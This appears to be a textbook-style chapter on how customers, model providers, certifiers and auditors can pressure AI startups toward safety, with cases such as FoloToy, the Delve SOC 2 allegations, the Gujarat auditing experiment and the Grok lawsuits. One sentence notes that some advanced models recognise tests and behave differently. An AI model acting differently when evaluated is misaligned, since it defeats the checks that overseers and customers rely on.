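A clinic can demand proof of insurance before it buys a startup's AI assistant, even if no law requires the startup to be insured. The contract can also require tests, inspections and certificates. The company that supplies the model can set its own conditions and switch the product off if the startup breaks them.

### What a business customer can demand

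Large customers often start with a security questionnaire, which can run to hundreds of questions about passwords, backups and staff access. The answers protect the customer better if the contract treats them as promises, because the customer can then cancel or sue over a false one. Audit rights let the customer inspect the supplier's records or test the product. Since January 2025, European Union law has required banks to include these rights in contracts for technology that supports their critical functions, so a startup selling to those banks can't easily refuse them.

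In an indemnity, the startup promises to cover the customer's losses if someone else sues the customer. The promise is worth only what the startup can pay. If the clinic assistant company promised up to $1 million to each of 200 clinics, it could owe up to $200 million. With $19 million in the bank and a $5 million insurance policy, it could pay 12% of that. Customers therefore often require insurance as well.

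These demands can change what a startup spends. In the earlier example, the company skipped $100,000 of filters and monitoring because they would save it only $60,000. If a hospital group refuses to sign without them, they become worth buying as long as the contract would bring in more than $40,000 in profit. The hospital group could also make the company waste money by demanding the second outside audit, which cost more than the harm it prevented.

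England's National Health Service requires suppliers of health software to have a qualified clinician oversee safety, keep a log of possible hazards and make a written case that the product is safe enough to use. But in June 2025 the service warned that staff were widely using AI note-taking tools that did not meet its requirements. Purchasing rules have little effect if doctors can sign up for a product without going through the purchasing department.

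Small clinics have less power. A clinic that pays $20,000 a year for the assistant can't spend $100,000 testing it, and the startup can afford to lose that clinic as a customer. If 200 clinics shared the cost of the test, each would pay $500, but each would have an incentive to let the others pay.

How many AI startups face serious demands is unclear, because much of the evidence comes from people with something to sell. An article in ImpactAlpha claims that large companies' stricter purchasing rules are making responsible AI a sales requirement, but it gives no figure, and its writer works for Reframe Venture. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing* (Constantin, 2026) describes billboards and a truck that a compliance company sent around New York to warn startups that they were losing deals without a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses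 how a company protects its customers' data. The warning is plausible and fits the earlier finding that startups sharing data with large technology firms were more likely to have AI principles. However, customers who insist on data protection may never ask whether a startup's AI gives dangerous advice.

### What a model provider can demand

Most application developers must accept their model provider's usage policy, and some of these policies require specific precautions. Anthropic's policy, updated in September 2025, requires a qualified professional to review medical advice before it reaches a consumer and requires the developer to disclose that it uses AI. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bans tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

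Having a professional review the clinic assistant's replies would be expensive. If the product sends 300 replies a day and a nurse takes a minute to check each one, the review takes five hours a day. The provider can see what patients ask and what the model answers, but it can't easily see whether a nurse read the answer before the patient did. A startup that skipped the review might go unnoticed until somebody got hurt.

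Providers can also reward precautions. Microsoft promises to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its AI produces if they keep the required safeguards on. Developers who build their own products on certain models must also test for copied material and keep a report of the results. Microsoft could make a similar offer for injuries, but the cost would be much less predictable.

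Providers sometimes cut developers off. In 2021 OpenAI told Jason Rohrer to add filters and monitoring to his website, which let people talk to simulations of the dead. He refused, and OpenAI ended his access. In November 2025 OpenAI suspended the toy company FoloToy after a consumer group found that its talking teddy bear discussed sex and explained how to light matches. FoloToy withdrew the bear but resumed sales later that month, after saying it had strengthened the safeguards.

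The toy case shows how fast a provider can act compared with a court. But the consumer group, not OpenAI, found the fault, and the bear was already on sale by then. These cases don't show how many violations providers miss or tolerate. A provider earns money from every reply, so it has some reason not to investigate a large customer closely.

Model providers can also cut off access for reasons other than safety. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the coding startup Windsurf's direct access to its models after reports that OpenAI, a competitor, planned to buy the company. A startup that fears losing its supplier for commercial reasons may arrange to use models from several providers. That protects the business, but it also weakens each provider's ability to enforce safety rules by threatening to cut off access.

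### Why careful companies may earn no more

Customers can reward safe products only if they can recognise them. Economists call a market where buyers can't judge quality a "market for lemons", after George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars, in which buyers who can't spot a bad car won't pay the full price for a good one.

Suppose half the AI medical assistants on sale are careful products and half are careless. A clinic would pay $30,000 a year for a careful one and $10,000 for a careless one. A careful assistant costs $22,000 per clinic to supply, and a careless one costs $8,000. If clinics can't tell them apart, they offer the average value, $20,000, which is less than it costs to supply a careful one. A certificate that costs $3,000 per clinic could help, depending on which suppliers can get one.

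| Situation | Careful company's profit per clinic | Careless company's profit per clinic |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate | −$2,000 | $12,000 |
| Only careful companies can get a certificate | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Any company can get a certificate | −$5,000 | $9,000 |

Without a certificate, careful companies lose money and either cut their precautions or leave the market. A certificate that anyone can buy makes things worse, because careful companies pay for it and still can't charge more. A certificate keeps careless companies out only if getting it dishonestly costs them more than $20,000 per clinic, including what they expect to lose if someone exposes them.

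Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) apply Akerlof's argument to AI in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a Digital Trust Council paper, and propose independent certification as the remedy. They don't think companies can solve the problem by publishing more. A company that describes its product's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and potential plaintiffs material to use against it, while a rival that keeps quiet does not. Buyers also have little reason to trust claims that nobody has checked.

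Papakonstantinou and colleagues also object that most tests examine a model on its own. The clinic assistant also depends on the startup's instructions, the clinic's procedures and patients who may describe their symptoms badly, so a model that passes the provider's tests can still do harm at the clinic. Tests before release also miss later changes, and some advanced models can recognise a test and behave differently. They therefore want certifiers to keep checking products while they are in use.

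They also want evidence that a product does some good, beyond avoiding harm. Their certificate would have several levels, like the LEED scheme for green buildings, so a company could start with basic evidence and work up. The certifiers would have no financial ties to the AI industry, and someone would regularly check that different certifiers reached similar verdicts.

The proposal's main precedent is SOC 2, which no law required. It spread because large customers began asking suppliers for it and startups wanted their business. This is good evidence that buyers can spread a standard, but it doesn't show that customers' data became safer. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rely on the small and probably unrepresentative Reframe survey for their claim that investors value responsible AI but can't assess it.

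They consider the objection that companies lack the data certification would require, and reply that leading laboratories already run tests, monitor their systems and record incidents. That is much less true of a twelve-person startup. Proving benefit would be harder still. To show reliably that the clinic assistant cut a medical complication from 2% of patients to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 patients in each of two groups. A startup with ten small clinics might wait years for that many suitable patients.

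Another objection is that governments should set the rules. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that law has more authority and force, but argue that certification can take effect before legislation is ready.

### The certificates on offer in 2026

AI startups can already choose from many standards, though most examine a company's procedures more closely than its product.

| Standard | What it covers | What a clinic still wouldn't know |
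|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Protection of customers' data | Whether the assistant gives dangerous advice |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A company's system for managing information security | Whether the assistant gives dangerous advice |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's system for managing AI | How often this product makes mistakes |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | American government guidance on AI risks | Whether the company really follows it, since NIST issues no certificate |
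| IEEE CertifAIEd | Ethical questions such as bias, privacy and transparency | Whether patients are better off |
| Digital Trust Label | Security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users | Whether patients are better off |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards on AI agents, including repeated outside tests | Whether the tests resemble its own patients' questions |

Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated ten standards, laws and other tools, including four from this table: ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework, IEEE CertifAIEd and the Digital Trust Label. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, scored "strong" for giving buyers a usable signal. Six of the ten, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, gave buyers no such signal. No tool scored "strong" for evidence of a product's effect on people.

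AIUC-1 differs from the others because its developer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for AI products. Like an insurer, the company may therefore want accurate tests, but it may also want to win customers quickly.

### Nearly identical reports

Many companies can hold a certificate even if nobody does the checks behind it. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sold software that collected evidence for SOC 2 and similar standards, and promised to finish in days what usually took weeks or months. In January 2026 one of its founders said it had more than 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*. On its page on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, Delve also offered help with ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and customers' security questionnaires.

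An anonymous group of former customers, writing as deepdelver in *Delve*, accused the company Delve of inventing records of board meetings and tests that never took place. The group also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and sent them to firms that signed without checking. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group examined 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and found that 493 were nearly identical, including their grammatical errors.

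Delve disputes parts of this account and says its customers choose their own auditors, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Identical wording doesn't prove that every company lacked the safeguards described, since software can also fill in standard text for an honest company. But a customer reading one of these reports would have learned very little about the startup that supplied it.

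Delve's reputation suffered quickly. Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed it, removed Delve from its directory, and the two parted ways, according to Infinity Compliance. That gives other compliance companies a reason to be careful, though only a leak exposed the reports.

American accountants were already worried about similar reports. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which doesn't mention Delve, warns that some accounting firms rely too heavily on compliance software and produce the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. Accountants who review another firm's work often can't spot this repetition from one report, so the AICPA, the profession's national body, now tells them to compare several, often about five, when they see signs of trouble.

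### Changing who pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can choose one that is quick, cheap and lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when companies lose that choice. The experiment took place in Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

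Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers chose the auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, averaging 45,000 rupees, high enough to cover the work.
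- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the best half.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of the readings exceeded it. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Among the engineers' readings, 19% fell in that range.

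The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all the pollutants measured. Factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount relative to the usual variation between readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from accurate reports.

Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly where the factory wasn't paying them, so better auditors joining the new system don't explain the result. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Copying the central fund without the repeat measurements might achieve much less.

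Large customers or insurers could try something similar with AI startups by collecting a fee from each startup, assigning testers at random and repeating a fifth of the tests. If a test costs $100,000, the repeats would add about $20,000 per startup. Each startup would have to keep a copy of the version tested, because a repeat two weeks later on an updated product might give a different result even if the first test was accurate.

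Somebody would also have to act on a bad result, because honest reports about the clinic assistant would have less effect if clinics filed them without reading them. Gujarat's regulator, for example, had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment.

### A safety programme without penalties

The American chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Members had to accept ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 practices. The codes required members to reduce pollution but didn't specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress, and the association had never expelled one for failing to comply.

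King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. The study used government data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and adjusted for plant size and product type.

Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members when the programme began. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme made members better. It may not have made them worse either, because the difference was no longer statistically significant after allowing for lasting differences between companies.

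A before-and-after comparison supports the same conclusion. From 1990, non-members' annual reduction in toxic emissions was about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' was only about 2 points larger. The programme might still have helped indirectly by drawing attention to companies that hadn't joined. Members might also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

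King and Lenox explain the result partly by arguing that a company with a poor record could gain respectability by joining and then do little, because outsiders couldn't easily tell members apart. An AI startup with weak safeguards would have the same reason to sign a voluntary pledge.

They contrast this with the American nuclear industry's inspection body, which twice passed its findings to a government regulator. In one of those cases, the regulator shut a plant down. A defender of Responsible Care quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said that a new management system had replaced the programme's codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* reports King's later view that successful schemes usually have both impartial checks and pressure from governments or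 campaigners.

### People outside the contract

Contracts and certificates mostly protect the customer who asks for them. A clinic has some reason to protect its patients, who can leave or sue. A company that buys a voice generator for its advertisements has no such reason to protect strangers from fraudsters, and might prefer a product with fewer restrictions. A model provider's ban on impersonation could help those strangers, but only if the provider notices the fraud and is willing to lose the customer.

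Consumer apps largely escape pressure from business customers because individual users, such as teenagers who download companion chatbots, don't send questionnaires or negotiate indemnities. Model providers' terms don't always apply to these apps either. Character.AI trained its own models, so no outside model provider could have shut down its characters.

State consumer-protection law can partly fill the gap by holding companies to what they tell the public. In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and related companies over the chatbot Grok. The states accuse the companies of calling their safeguards effective while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who hadn't consented (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). A nonprofit that didn't assess consent estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images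 in 11 days.

SpaceX isn't a startup, but a small developer that advertises safety it hasn't tested could face the same kind of claim. Virginia's case depends on what the companies said or concealed, so a similar case would be weaker against a developer that makes no promises. Oregon also challenges how the companies designed the product. That argument could matter more to the people in the images, many of whom may never have used Grok or read about its safeguards.
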